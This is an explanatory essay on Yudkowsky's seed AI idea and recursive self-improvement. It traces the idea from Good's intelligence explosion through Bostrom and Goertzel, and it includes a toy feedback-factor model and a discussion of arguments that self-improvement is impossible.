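# Recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI, not a shortcut to general AI

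## What is a seed AI, and what does the claim say?

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and modify its own workings and to keep improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s. He later worked on the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to build such a system.

The idea depends on two others. General intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and act competently across many unrelated domains, which people have and a chess program lacks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself, or to its successors, raise its ability to make further improvements. A compiler, which turns human-written code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and run faster afterwards. This doesn't meet the definition, because the compiler still has only the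 same optimisation methods and soon has nothing left to optimise. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reserved the word "recursive" for software that becomes better at improving itself.

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a modest self-improving program could not be relied on to grow into a general intelligence more or less by itself, even though he wanted to build a seed AI and had reason to hope that it would.

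### Good's argument

The classic statement of the underlying idea is by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

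This argument begins above the human level. Good did not expect self-improvement to produce the first ultraintelligent machine; people had to build it, and he thought the price would be very high. He pictured a huge artificial neural network that instructors would teach much as they teach a child. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he reckoned, simulating a whole brain might take a hundred billion dollars. The one bargain in his account comes at the top of the scale. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one. (He also thought it more probable than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century. The argument does not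 depend on the date.)

Good left open whether a machine less able than its designers could reach their level by improving itself. The seed AI is a proposal about such machines.

### The sentence and its setting

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is mostly about general intelligence itself, which Yudkowsky took to be a "supersystem", a mind made of many specialised subsystems that depend on one another. In the last part, he assumed some success in building one and considered what might happen next. He wrote there, in section 3.2, that recursive self-improvement "is a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to ..."

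The word "cheap" is a response to an argument based on the growth of human knowledge. That growth has accelerated because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, while human brains have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. He expected a seed AI to show strong self-improvement, in which the improvements also raise the ability of whatever is doing the improving. According to the argument, if culture grew exponentially with a fixed improver, a program whose improver also improves must grow at least as fast, so its builders could start from almost nothing.

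Yudkowsky thought this inference failed at the start. Culture had a powerful improver, the human brain, from the beginning, but a young seed AI has a very weak one. Nothing guarantees it exponential progress early on, when human programmers would do nearly all the improving. "Cheap" thus refers to what builders would save if they could write a small unintelligent core and leave the rest to feedback.

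He did not think an AI would have to match humans before it began to improve on its programmers' work. With a built-in sense for code, comparable to human sight, it might program better than humans while it was still inferior to them in most other ways. But the builders would still have to create a functioning mind, however poor, with all the necessary parts working together. He described the likely starting point as a "complete but imbecilic mind", and added that primitive did not mean architecturally simple.

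In a mailing-list reply in February of the same year, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that is safe and benevolent towards people. He gave no derivation for these numbers, but he clearly counted self-improvement as extra work on top of general intelligence, not as a way of reducing the work general intelligence requires.

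### Order, cost and consequence

The sentence runs together three claims, about order, cost and consequence, and evidence against one of them can leave the other two standing.

Under this claim, strong self-improvement arrives only after a system has substantial general intelligence. A counterexample would be a program with no broad competence that kept getting better at improving itself, through its own changes, until it became generally intelligent. A program that improves for a while and then stops would not count, since Yudkowsky expected that. He qualified the claim later in the essay, calling it the best current strategy to treat general cognition as a prerequisite but conceding that in theory it "might not be required", because evolution had managed without it. He also asked for "significant" general intelligence without setting a threshold, so a defender can always reply that a seed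 which succeeded must have had enough. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance what the starting program can do outside its own field.

The claim about effort is that self-improvement does not spare the builders the hard work of creating general intelligence. It would be false if a small team wrote a short program, left it to improve itself, and got a general intelligence for far less design work than building one directly would have taken. If a narrow code-rewriting program reached general intelligence, but only after its makers had spent thirty years engineering it, Yudkowsky would be wrong about the order, but his claim about effort would still hold. If general intelligence took little design work for some other reason, such as a single learning method producing it from enough data, he would be seriously wrong about how much builders have to design by hand, but self-improvement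 would not be what saved them the work.

The claim calls self-improvement a consequence, meaning that it follows once general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky argues that if people build an AI and improve it until it is roughly as capable as they are, then improving its source code is a programming problem that humans have solved. He thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that a machine with human-equivalent intelligence could never master the same problem. It would count against the claim if such a machine, with access to its own code and plenty of time and hardware, could not improve itself.

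The argument supports some self-improvement but does not, by itself, support unlimited self-improvement. In this scenario, humans have solved the problems leading up to the human level, and the next ones may be harder. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had any idea where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast progress would go from there.

Humans are an awkward case for the claim because they have general intelligence but have not redesigned their brains in the 50,000 to 100,000 years that Yudkowsky says modern humans have existed. He explains that people can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect or rewrite their neurons. So the claim requires both general intelligence and a design that the system can examine and change, which is presumably why he wrote "a consequence of seed AI" and not "of general intelligence". But if a seed AI is by definition an AI built to improve itself,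 saying that it does so adds little. The substantive part of the claim is that people who can build a general intelligence can also build a seed AI.

### From 1998 to 2002

The claim about consequence is the oldest of the three. The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He started to list the properties of a seed AI that would decide the matter, then realised that the list should be a page of its own. It became "Coding a Transhuman AI", which Yudkowsky (1998) announced on a mailing list that September, half finished. He used "Power" to mean a superintelligence, and one of the page's alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

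At the time, he predicted that the AI would be stuck until it understood its own architecture, and would then rise quickly from somewhere below the human level to above it. With an unlucky amount of computing power, it might stall at the human level, but he estimated this would last ten years at most. He therefore expected self-improvement to cover the last stretch up to human ability as well as everything above it.

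A year later, in another mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his invention and defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, although understanding one's own source code is itself a demanding requirement.

In one respect, these early writings presented seed AI as the easier route. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) aimed to reach smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose seed AI partly because he judged AI easier to develop than the enhancement of human intelligence. The seed would be "initially dumber than human". He named EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb, as the best existing example of a seed AI, although it came nowhere near the general intelligence he called a prerequisite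 in 2002.

In the same document, however, Yudkowsky expected that building a mind would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding", and he dismissed the older hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted open-source volunteers and a whole commercial industry to share the work. Answering a question on the mailing list that June, Yudkowsky (1999) had already said that he lacked massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community.

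After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note to the plan saying that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources than he had thought. So he did present seed AI as easier than a rival route to superhuman intelligence, and later as less demanding than he had first supposed, but he did not present it in either case as a way to get a mind without building one.

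Yudkowsky's writing increasingly focused on general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2000) announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" as a guide to building a self-improving AI, and also declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. Yudkowsky's notice on the Foresight Institute's site, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, described it as a paper on how to build a general intelligence, along with the issues specific to an AI that modifies itself. By 2001 the successor document was titled "General Intelligence and Seed AI". *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) set two first milestones, neither of which involves self-improvement. The first is that the parts work in isolation, and the second is that they all work together to produce one thought, with the programmers arranging every step beforehand. The 2002 essay dropped seed AI from the title and moved it to the final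 part, and the printed version, Yudkowsky (2007), kept that structure.

### Later definitions

Later writers loosened the term. Trenor's *Seed AI*, the reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably begin with "minimal intelligence" and evolve over many iterations to the human level or beyond. The earliest drafts of the entry use "sub-human intelligence" where later ones use "minimal". One intermediate draft contrasts seed AI with IBM's Watson and Cycorp's Cyc, on the grounds that such projects try to create a mind with human-equivalent intelligence immediately.

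The entry omits the substantial general intelligence that has to exist before self-improvement is useful, and the long period in which programmers do most of the work. A newcomer will probably picture a small program that grows into a great mind under the right starting conditions, which is very nearly the "cheap way" that Yudkowsky had ruled out. A charitable reader can infer the first omission, because the entry does call the system a general intelligence, and "minimal" could mean a complete mind in a primitive state, as it would have for Yudkowsky. The copy on the AI Alignment Forum also requires the system to understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own programming, which is a lot to expect of a minimal intelligence.

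The philosopher Nick Bostrom at first stayed closer to the original. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a seed AI as a "sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable machine intelligence" that uses its intelligence to create a smarter version of itself. He placed this on the path from human-level machines to superintelligence, so the process begins after machines have reached general intelligence.

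His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, has a more permissive version. Bostrom compared a seed AI with the "child machine" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a program that learns until it reaches adult ability. As Bostrom read Turing, a child machine accumulates content but keeps a more or less fixed architecture, whereas a seed AI improves its architecture too. At first it might do so by trial and error or with help from its programmers, and later by understanding how it works. Bostrom wrote that this understanding could come from general intelligence across many domains or from passing some threshold in one especially relevant field, such as computer science or mathematics.

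Bostrom's definition accepts ability in a single field, so a system that programs better than any human but is poor at most other things could be a seed AI. This bears directly on the claim about order, because such a system could lack the general mind that Yudkowsky considered a prerequisite. Yudkowsky had allowed only that an AI with a general mind might surpass humans at programming before it equalled them in general. Bostrom could imagine an intelligence explosion starting from a system below human level in most respects, with a special talent for coding and AI research. He also differed on how much work a seed AI would take. He thought it likely that somebody could in principle write one on an ordinary personal computer, and conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon have the right insight for it. In that case, the obstacle is more a missing idea than a large amount of design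 work.

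## How could skills, talents and subsystems improve one another?

Bostrom suggested that outstanding ability in a single field might be enough to start self-improvement. If an ability such as programming has its own separate machinery, builders can write that machinery and leave out the rest of the mind. Yudkowsky thought that any skill, including programming, depends on many parts of a mind at once. This was why he thought a seed AI would take so much work to build, and it was also how he explained that its skills could later improve the parts that produced them.

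### A mind made of parts

Yudkowsky models the supersystem on the body. The heart supplies oxygen to the other organs, and losing it kills a person rather than just slowing them down. Running down prey requires a heart, but it isn't the heart's function. A cognitive subsystem likewise has an internal job, such as forming memories or directing attention, while the whole mind plays chess or writes code.

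A system of interdependent parts is of little use until nearly all the parts are present. Yudkowsky gave the simplified example of an eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Evolution can therefore keep a complicated organ only if almost every member of the species has all the genes for it. He concluded that clever people differ from others only by slight variations on machinery that everyone shares, and that AI builders have to reproduce that shared machinery.

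He blamed many of the field's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one process would explain intelligence in the way that one equation can explain many physical facts. Search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms caught on, he thought, because each is useful by itself, without a store of other machinery around it. He accepted that some of these methods can learn many different tasks, but not that any of them amounts to a mind. (Whether people have to design the parts of a supersystem, or whether training can produce them, is a separate dispute.)

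The parts lie on five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest level is code, which corresponds to neurons in a person. The second is the sensory modalities, such as sight, which pick out features in raw input. The third is concepts, which are patterns that the mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse. The fourth is thoughts, which are structures of concepts that the mind puts together for one occasion. The highest is deliberation, the sequence of thoughts by which a mind explains, predicts, plans and designs.

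Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He himself saw a pyramid with smoothed edges, in what he guessed was less than a second. In that time his mind had applied one concept to another, turned a flat shape into a solid one, and rounded off the glass edges because sharp glass cuts. He could observe the result but hardly any of the steps. The example also shows that some levels of the mind are easier to change than others. People can replace a thought at will and revise a concept with experience, but they cannot change how their visual system works.

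### Why one ability draws on many parts

Subsystems together produce cognitive talents, which are broad mental abilities such as analogy and planning. These talents combine with acquired expertise, the knowledge and skill gained from experience, to produce domain competencies, which are practical skills such as programming.

Yudkowsky described the links between subsystems and talents, and between talents and skills, as many-to-many. Planning needs memory, attention and imagery, and memory also serves analogy and language. Programming needs planning and analogy as well as knowledge of programming languages, and planning also helps with organising a journey. There is therefore no single "programming" part that a builder could write by itself.

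A subsystem that looks narrow may have wider uses. Scientists generally link face recognition to one region of the human brain. Yudkowsky cited Carey's suggestion, based on the deficits of patients with brain damage, that the same machinery helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. A designer who left it out because the AI would never meet people might unknowingly lose a general ability.

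He allowed that some subsystems may contribute mainly to one talent. But he warned that if more computing power for a subsystem improves a talent, that doesn't mean the subsystem could produce the talent alone, just as a stronger heart may make a better runner even though a heart can't run. He thought programmers were especially prone to this mistake because they ordinarily turn their own thoughts about one problem into code that solves that problem. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was built this way, and its method doesn't extend beyond chess.

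Yudkowsky took the idea of an "ability surface" from a June 2001 talk by the AI developer Peter Voss. The surface represents a mind's abilities in all fields, with hills and spikes where it is strong. A spike in chess leaves the rest of the surface unchanged, but a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest, because better learning adds to expertise in every field and a better subsystem helps every talent that depends on it.

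Programming is an unusual skill for an AI to have because the AI itself consists of programs. But exceptional programming skill improves the AI's other abilities only if the AI can apply it to the parts those abilities share. A system that writes excellent accounting software but doesn't understand how its own memory works has an isolated skill, much like Deep Blue's skill at chess.

### Three ways back

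Subsystems influence talents, which in turn influence competencies. A seed AI can also work in the other direction, using a competency to improve something that the competency depends on. Yudkowsky said this can happen in expertise, in talents and in subsystems. An imaginary AI whose strongest skill is programming shows the difference between them.

The AI improves its expertise through ordinary learning, as human programmers do. It writes a program, watches it fail, finds the fault and remembers it. The next time, it recognises the same kind of fault at once and can attempt a harder program, from which it can learn new things. This adds to what the AI knows without changing how it learns.

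The second loop changes the talents. People don't consciously control much of their thinking, such as which memory comes to mind or how a concept forms, and they can't inspect the process. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do some of this work deliberately. It might observe that extra computing power helps an internal process produce useful thoughts in certain situations, and then supply that power when they arise. It might also write new routines and build them into its thinking. He compared this to Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that fed into his intuitive sense of the board.

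Suppose the imaginary AI is poor at analogy and often fails to see that two programs do the same job in different ways. It writes a routine that compares the structure of two things step by step, and runs it whenever it looks for an analogy. Its skill at programming has improved its talent for analogy, which can help it with biology or law as well as with code. If it becomes an even better programmer, it can write a better routine.

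In the third loop, the AI rewrites the subsystems themselves. Yudkowsky discussed how human developers might redesign one of them, memory, for a computer. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take no more than about 200 steps in a row in that time. It may therefore have to compare a new experience with all its stored memories at the same time. A computer can take billions of steps a second but does far fewer things at once. Yudkowsky proposed "fuzzy hashing", which stores similar memories in the same location so that the computer needs to search only a few places. If the imaginary AI could change its own memory like this, it would recall different things in every task, including improving itself further.

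Yudkowsky wrote that each of these changes takes more advanced intelligence than the one before. He did not argue for this order there, but much of an argument can be put together from the rest of the essay. One possible reason is that the later changes have less direct effects. A programmer who learns a new technique quickly finds out whether it works, because the program runs or crashes. To improve a talent, the AI has to judge which of its own thoughts were useful over many tasks. To redesign a subsystem, it has to trace a connection from lines of code to a mental process, and from that process to better thinking.

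Yudkowsky divided this kind of understanding into four stages. An AI at the first stage can rearrange code without changing the method, as an optimising compiler does. At the second, it knows what a piece of code is for, so it can see that two ways of storing a list serve the same purpose. At the third, it can relate a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to a particular algorithm. Only an AI at the fourth stage understands intelligence as the product of the whole system, well enough to invent a process that contributes to it in a new way. Its inventions may still be no better than what the programmers had already written.

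Some parts of a mind are also more fragile than others. A concept drawn from many messy examples usually survives a small error, whereas one random change to ordinary code is likely to make it crash. Mistakes at lower levels also spread further. An AI that learns something false about one programming language will write some bad programs, but one that damages its memory will get worse at everything, including finding the damage.

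The order is not strict, however. Redesigning a subsystem has to come last, but tuning one can come much earlier. Compilers improve low-level code without general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected a young AI to begin with small parts of itself, for which the programmers could supply a simple measure of success. An AI might therefore make its memory search faster long before it could improve its talent for analogy.

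### When the AI becomes a cause of itself

When an AI improves one of its components, it becomes a cause of that component alongside the programmers. Yudkowsky called this self-encapsulation, and it increases as the AI builds or improves more of the system.

If an AI can alter its own components, an improvement made by either the AI or its programmers can lead to others. Suppose the AI has rewritten its memory search, and its programmers then give it a better planner. With that planner, it can return to the memory search and find a design it missed the first time. This is a secondary improvement, triggered by the programmers' work but made by the AI. If the better memory then enables the AI to improve something else, that is a tertiary improvement. A component that only the programmers can alter stays as it is until they return to it.

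Yudkowsky cautioned that a secondary improvement need not lead to a tertiary one. He expected that if the AI had rebuilt only a few small components, the secondary effects would also be small, and not comparable to what the programmers achieved directly.

The AI must also be able to take a component apart, which Yudkowsky thought far more likely if it had made the component itself. In his example, a programmer gives the AI the idea of "five" through a built-in counter that labels any group of billiard balls with its number. The AI can recognise five balls instantly, but it can't count five groups of balls, or five of its own thoughts, unless the programmer planned for those cases too.

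The AI could instead work the idea out for itself. It would remember one group of five objects, pair its members with those of a new group, and check that nothing was left over on either side. This method is much slower than the built-in counter, but the AI can vary it. If it allows leftovers in the new group, it has "at least five". If it requires them, it has "more than five". If it compares any two groups instead of using the remembered one, it has "the same number as". The built-in counter has no such steps to vary, a defect Yudkowsky called opacity. Programmers who take the quick route get an AI that is more capable at first but less able to improve on what they gave it.

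### Weak and strong self-improvement

The three loops also make the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement more precise. Human culture, the weak case that Yudkowsky used to argue against easy bootstrapping, is in effect the first loop carried out by a whole species, whose expertise grows while its brains stay the same. The second and third loops would make self-improvement strong because they change whatever is doing the improving.

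His other weak case is evolution. Human ancestors changed at an accelerating pace because each adaptation for intelligence or language made new ones possible and increased the pressure to acquire them. This feedback took place among the genes, while evolution itself kept working by the same random variation and selection, without foresight.

Evolution can do little to change its own foundations, such as the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", which specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the spare words to a new amino acid would make new proteins possible, but that word already occurs throughout the genome. Changing its meaning would ruin almost everything built with it unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Yudkowsky pointed out that people routinely plan coordinated changes, which evolution cannot make.

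Neither case is quite pure. Organisms have evolved ways of developing that make useful mutations more likely, and Yudkowsky conceded that this improves the picture of evolution "somewhat". Culture is more debatable. People who have writing, algebra and the experimental method can solve problems that defeated their ancestors, so in one sense the improver has improved a great deal. Yudkowsky counted these tools as content because he took the improver to be the brain. If the improver is a scientist with her library and instruments, culture looks like a fairly strong case of self-improvement. The distinction between improver and content is clearer for an AI that rewrites its own source code, because the code is part of the improver.

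Culture's exponential growth doesn't guarantee anything about a seed AI's early progress or limit its later progress. By that later stage, the AI doing the improving would itself have changed, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a strong process would be limited to the speed of a weak one.

### A toy model of the feedback

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a line of dominoes. He argued that the effect of a single improvement matters less than its combined effect with all the improvements it triggers. He gave no equation for this. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

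Let *s* be the self-built share of the system, a number between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the response of that share to a gain in ability. If the AI becomes 1% more able and then reworks the parts it has built, those parts become *r*% better. Since they make up only a fraction *s* of the system, the whole system becomes *s* × *r* per cent better. This product is the feedback factor:

*k* = *s* × *r*

Now suppose that the programmers make the AI 10% more able. The AI reworks its own parts and gains a further 10*k* per cent. That gain lets it rework them again, for another 10*k*² per cent, and so on. The total is

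10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = 10 / (1 − *k*) per cent,

provided that *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

| Self-built share *s* | Response *r* | Feedback factor *k* | Programmers' gain | AI's first round | AI's second round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 10% | 0.25% | 0.006% | about 10.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 4% | 1.6% | about 16.7% |
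| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10% | 12% | 14.4% | grows until opportunities run out |

The first row is like a young seed AI, which improves itself so little that its programmers might not notice. In the second row the AI has rebuilt four-fifths of itself, and feedback adds two-thirds to what the programmers achieved. But each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and the AI soon stops improving until the programmers help it again. In the third row the gains grow with each round, and after nine rounds of the AI's own work the total gain would be about 260%.

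A large self-built share is not enough to push *k* above 1. Since *s* cannot be more than 1, *k* can exceed 1 only if *r* does. An AI that had rebuilt every part of itself, with a response of 0.9, would turn the programmers' 10% into 100% and then stop. An AI that had built only a twentieth of itself would need a response above 20. Small differences in *k* matter a great deal near the threshold. If *k* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the total doubles from 100% to 200%, so a forecaster would have to measure *k* very accurately to predict what such a system would do. Whether *k* exceeds 1 in any real system is disputed.

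The model is much simpler than any real AI. It doesn't specify how long a round takes, and a *k* of 1.2 would mean something very different if a round took an hour than if it took ten years. It also holds *s* and *r* constant. In practice *s* would rise as the AI rebuilt more of itself. *r* might fall as the AI used up the easy improvements, or rise if greater ability revealed kinds of improvement that it couldn't see before. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder, where the AI has to see enough opportunities from each rung to reach the next. If he was right that an AI can more easily improve the parts it made itself, *s* and *r* also aren't independent.

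The model makes other simplifications. It represents ability with one number, although the ability surface has many, and a small share of the system may matter more than the rest if it contains the planner. It treats every change as an improvement, whereas a real AI would also make harmful changes. The programmers act only once, and the AI never has to wait for hardware, data or experimental results. The model also adds percentage gains when it should compound them, which matters little for small gains but a lot for large ones.

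### Is self-modification circular?

Some critics argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible because the idea of an intelligence modifying itself is circular. One version of this objection is that a mind would already have to be smarter than it is to see what a smarter version would be like.

In an endnote, Yudkowsky called this objection a complete non sequitur, but argued that it would fail even if circularity were a problem, because it treats intelligence as one opaque thing. An AI can work on a subsystem instead of trying to increase its intelligence as a whole. A subsystem is a computational process quite different in character from the thinking that goes on above it. When the imaginary AI speeds up its memory search, it solves a problem about storing and finding records, and the solution would work just as well for another machine's memory.

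Another passage in the essay supports this reply. Yudkowsky observed that his sight detects edges whether or not he has any beliefs about edge detection, and would still do so if those beliefs were wildly wrong. A mind can run a subsystem without understanding it, so it can later study how the subsystem works and use that knowledge to improve it without any paradox.

This reply answers the objection that self-modification is impossible in principle, but a practical difficulty remains because the parts depend on one another. An AI that alters its memory may then use that memory to judge whether the change worked. If the new version forgets failures more easily, the AI will think it has improved. It can guard against this by keeping a copy of the old version and comparing the two on outside tests, as programmers do with ordinary software, provided the tests measure the right thing.

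### Cognitive synergy

AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the 2007 book containing Yudkowsky's essay, has a related account of how the parts of a mind help one another. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) asks whether any system must follow certain principles to reach advanced general intelligence with a feasible amount of computing power, and proposes "cognitive synergy" as a candidate. In his account, a mind has different kinds of memory for facts, procedures, sensations, episodes, attention and intentions, each with its own mechanism for creating knowledge. Each mechanism runs into its own combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply too fast to search, and general intelligence requires the mechanisms to help one another overcome these explosions.

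Goertzel and his colleagues applied the idea of cognitive synergy in an AI design called OpenCogPrime. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) described its use in controlling animated characters and robots, where learning how to do things and learning facts were supposed to help each other. They presented synergy as a hypothesis about what might support advanced AI.

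Goertzel (2017) later made the idea more exact in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, which first defined when a mental process is stuck. A process is stuck when it can find no available step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. The degree of stuckness is 1 minus the process's confidence that it knows how to move forward. To calculate that confidence, Goertzel multiplied four numbers for each outcome the process might aim for: how far the outcome would serve the system's goals, how good the evidence for that is, how likely the process is to bring the outcome about, and how good the evidence for that is. The confidence is the highest product among these outcomes.

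Two processes have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. In Goertzel's example, an AI already believes Bob is nice and needs to work out whether he is helpful. Logical inference might need a lot of computation to find the answer. It could take less to translate the belief into a form that an evolutionary learning program can use, run that program, and translate the answer back. Synergy is useful when the two translations and the second process together take much less computation than continuing with the first process.

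Goertzel conjectured that the two processes must be alike, but not too alike. Nearly identical processes get stuck in the same places, while processes with nothing in common can't use each other's partial results. This is plausible, but he said it needed much more investigation. His measure of synergy counts the situations in which exactly one process is stuck, so two processes that never exchange anything could score well simply by being good at different things. The measure doesn't capture whether they help each other, which depends on the translations between them.

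Goertzel and Yudkowsky both thought that general intelligence depends on specialised parts working closely together, and both would expect the loss of one part to weaken abilities that seem to have little to do with it. But in Goertzel's example, evolutionary learning gets inference past an obstacle without making inference itself any better, whereas in Yudkowsky's loops the part that receives help is permanently improved. A system could therefore have a lot of cognitive synergy and a feedback factor of zero.

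Synergy could still raise the feedback factor in a system that does rewrite itself, since an AI with several ways of approaching a problem is less likely to get stuck while redesigning its memory. Goertzel thought OpenCog, the software he was building his design on, might lead to such a system. OpenCog keeps its knowledge in one large network, which in principle could also hold the programs that do the thinking. Most of these programs ran outside the network, or in a less uniform form, for speed and the developers' convenience. He thought future versions might translate everything into a single simple language inside the network, and that this would help the system program itself.

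## Why would a weak program not improve itself into a strong one?

In the toy model, an AI with a feedback factor well below 1 gains a little from each improvement its programmers make and then stops. A weak program could escape this only by raising its own feedback factor until it passed 1. Yudkowsky thought nobody should count on that. His reasons appear at several points in the last part of the 2002 essay, and they fit together roughly like this:

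1. A weak AI understands only small parts of any complicated system, including itself.
2. If it improves itself with a fixed set of routines, it soon runs out of improvements that those routines can find.
3. If it searches for improvements instead, it pays exponentially more computation for steady gains, and it can only find improvements of certain kinds.
4. Its programmers understand more, so they do nearly all the early work.
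5. Its builders therefore cannot rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core.

### Testing the steps

Yudkowsky argued that a stupid AI has trouble understanding any complicated system, including itself, so the difficulty doesn't come from self-reference. This is partly true by definition, if "weak" means poor at understanding complicated things. Whether a system that is weak at most things must also be weak at code is an empirical question, and he allowed that an AI with a special sense for code might not be. The argument rules out early improvement that depends on understanding, but a program can also improve a part without understanding it, by changing it at random and keeping the change if a test score rises.

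A fixed routine stops improving itself once it has made every change it can find. This is close to a logical truth, and only how long the routine takes to stop is an empirical question. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a compiler that optimises itself might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes it gains nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about search, which is empirical. The claim rests on the fact that the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length. A string of 300 bits can store only about 37 letters, yet there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Practical searches avoid trying every program by making small changes and keeping the ones that help, which works well when partial progress earns a better score. Yudkowsky accepted that people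 could train neural networks and evolutionary programs on any problem with a path to the solution gradual enough for the available computing power. Without such a path, the amount of search needed grows exponentially with the program's length, and nobody in 2002 knew how much of intelligence lacked one.

Exponentially growing demands for computation are also easier to meet if computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Suppose each improvement takes ten times as much computation as the one before, and computing power grows tenfold every five years. The program then makes one improvement every five years. This progress is steady, but the chip makers are responsible for it, and the program isn't getting any better at improving itself. More computation also doesn't enable new kinds of improvement, which is the other half of the claim. A search through the possible settings of one design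 will not find a different design.

Whether programmers do nearly all the early work depends on how many programmers there are and how much hardware the AI has. Yudkowsky pointed out that programs never get bored and that compilers beat people at low-level optimisation mostly by doing more work. A program that is poor at making improvements might therefore outdo a few good programmers if it has enough computing power. The record of real programs, from EURISKO to language-model agents, is a better guide to this than argument.

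The conclusion is only that builders cannot rely on bootstrapping, not that it is impossible. Elsewhere in the essay Yudkowsky went further and wrote that an alleged AI without significant intelligence would "remain permanently stuck" at the level of an optimising compiler. This stronger claim isn't supported by the five steps and is hard to reconcile with what he conceded about evolution.

### Attempts at an impossibility proof

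Some critics have tried to show that no program could bootstrap itself. Yampolskiy collected a number of their arguments and added his own. One is the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. An AI that begins by understanding itself completely could lose this ability as it grows. The obstacle may be real, but like the charge of circularity, it matters less for a system that can work on one part at a time.

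Yampolskiy also sketched a formal proof that a program can't rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. If it did, the rewriting would be part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. The proof confuses what a program can do now with what it can eventually do. By the same reasoning, a six-year-old who can't do algebra could never learn it. A seed AI only has to become able to solve problems that it can't solve yet but can eventually.

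Yampolskiy reported Matthew Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce something. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the *n*th by running the process for the right number of rounds, so the description needs only the first program and the number *n*, which adds about 20 bits for a million rounds.

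A program with no outside input gains almost no information by improving itself. But information in this sense is different from ability, and the program could become much more able by finding faster ways to work things out. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page and perfect play follows from them, but nobody can play perfectly because working out the consequences takes too much computation. The program still couldn't learn about the outside world by examining only its own code. A seed AI would need observations or experiments for that.

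### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers doubted that a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and they called the belief that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Their doubt rested on experience rather than proof, and Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced it to decades of learning programs that got stuck at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepted the verdict on those programs but asked whether it applied to every possible program, or whether there was some level of ability, which he called "universality", at which a program could improve itself without limit.

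Universality isn't the same as human-level intelligence. People might build a machine as clever as themselves, and that machine might build another just as clever, without anyone ever building a cleverer one. Running faster wouldn't make a program universal either. Hall expected hardware to become a thousand times faster within ten years of the first human-level AI, so that the same program could read a book in a second, but it might still understand only what a person could with enough time.

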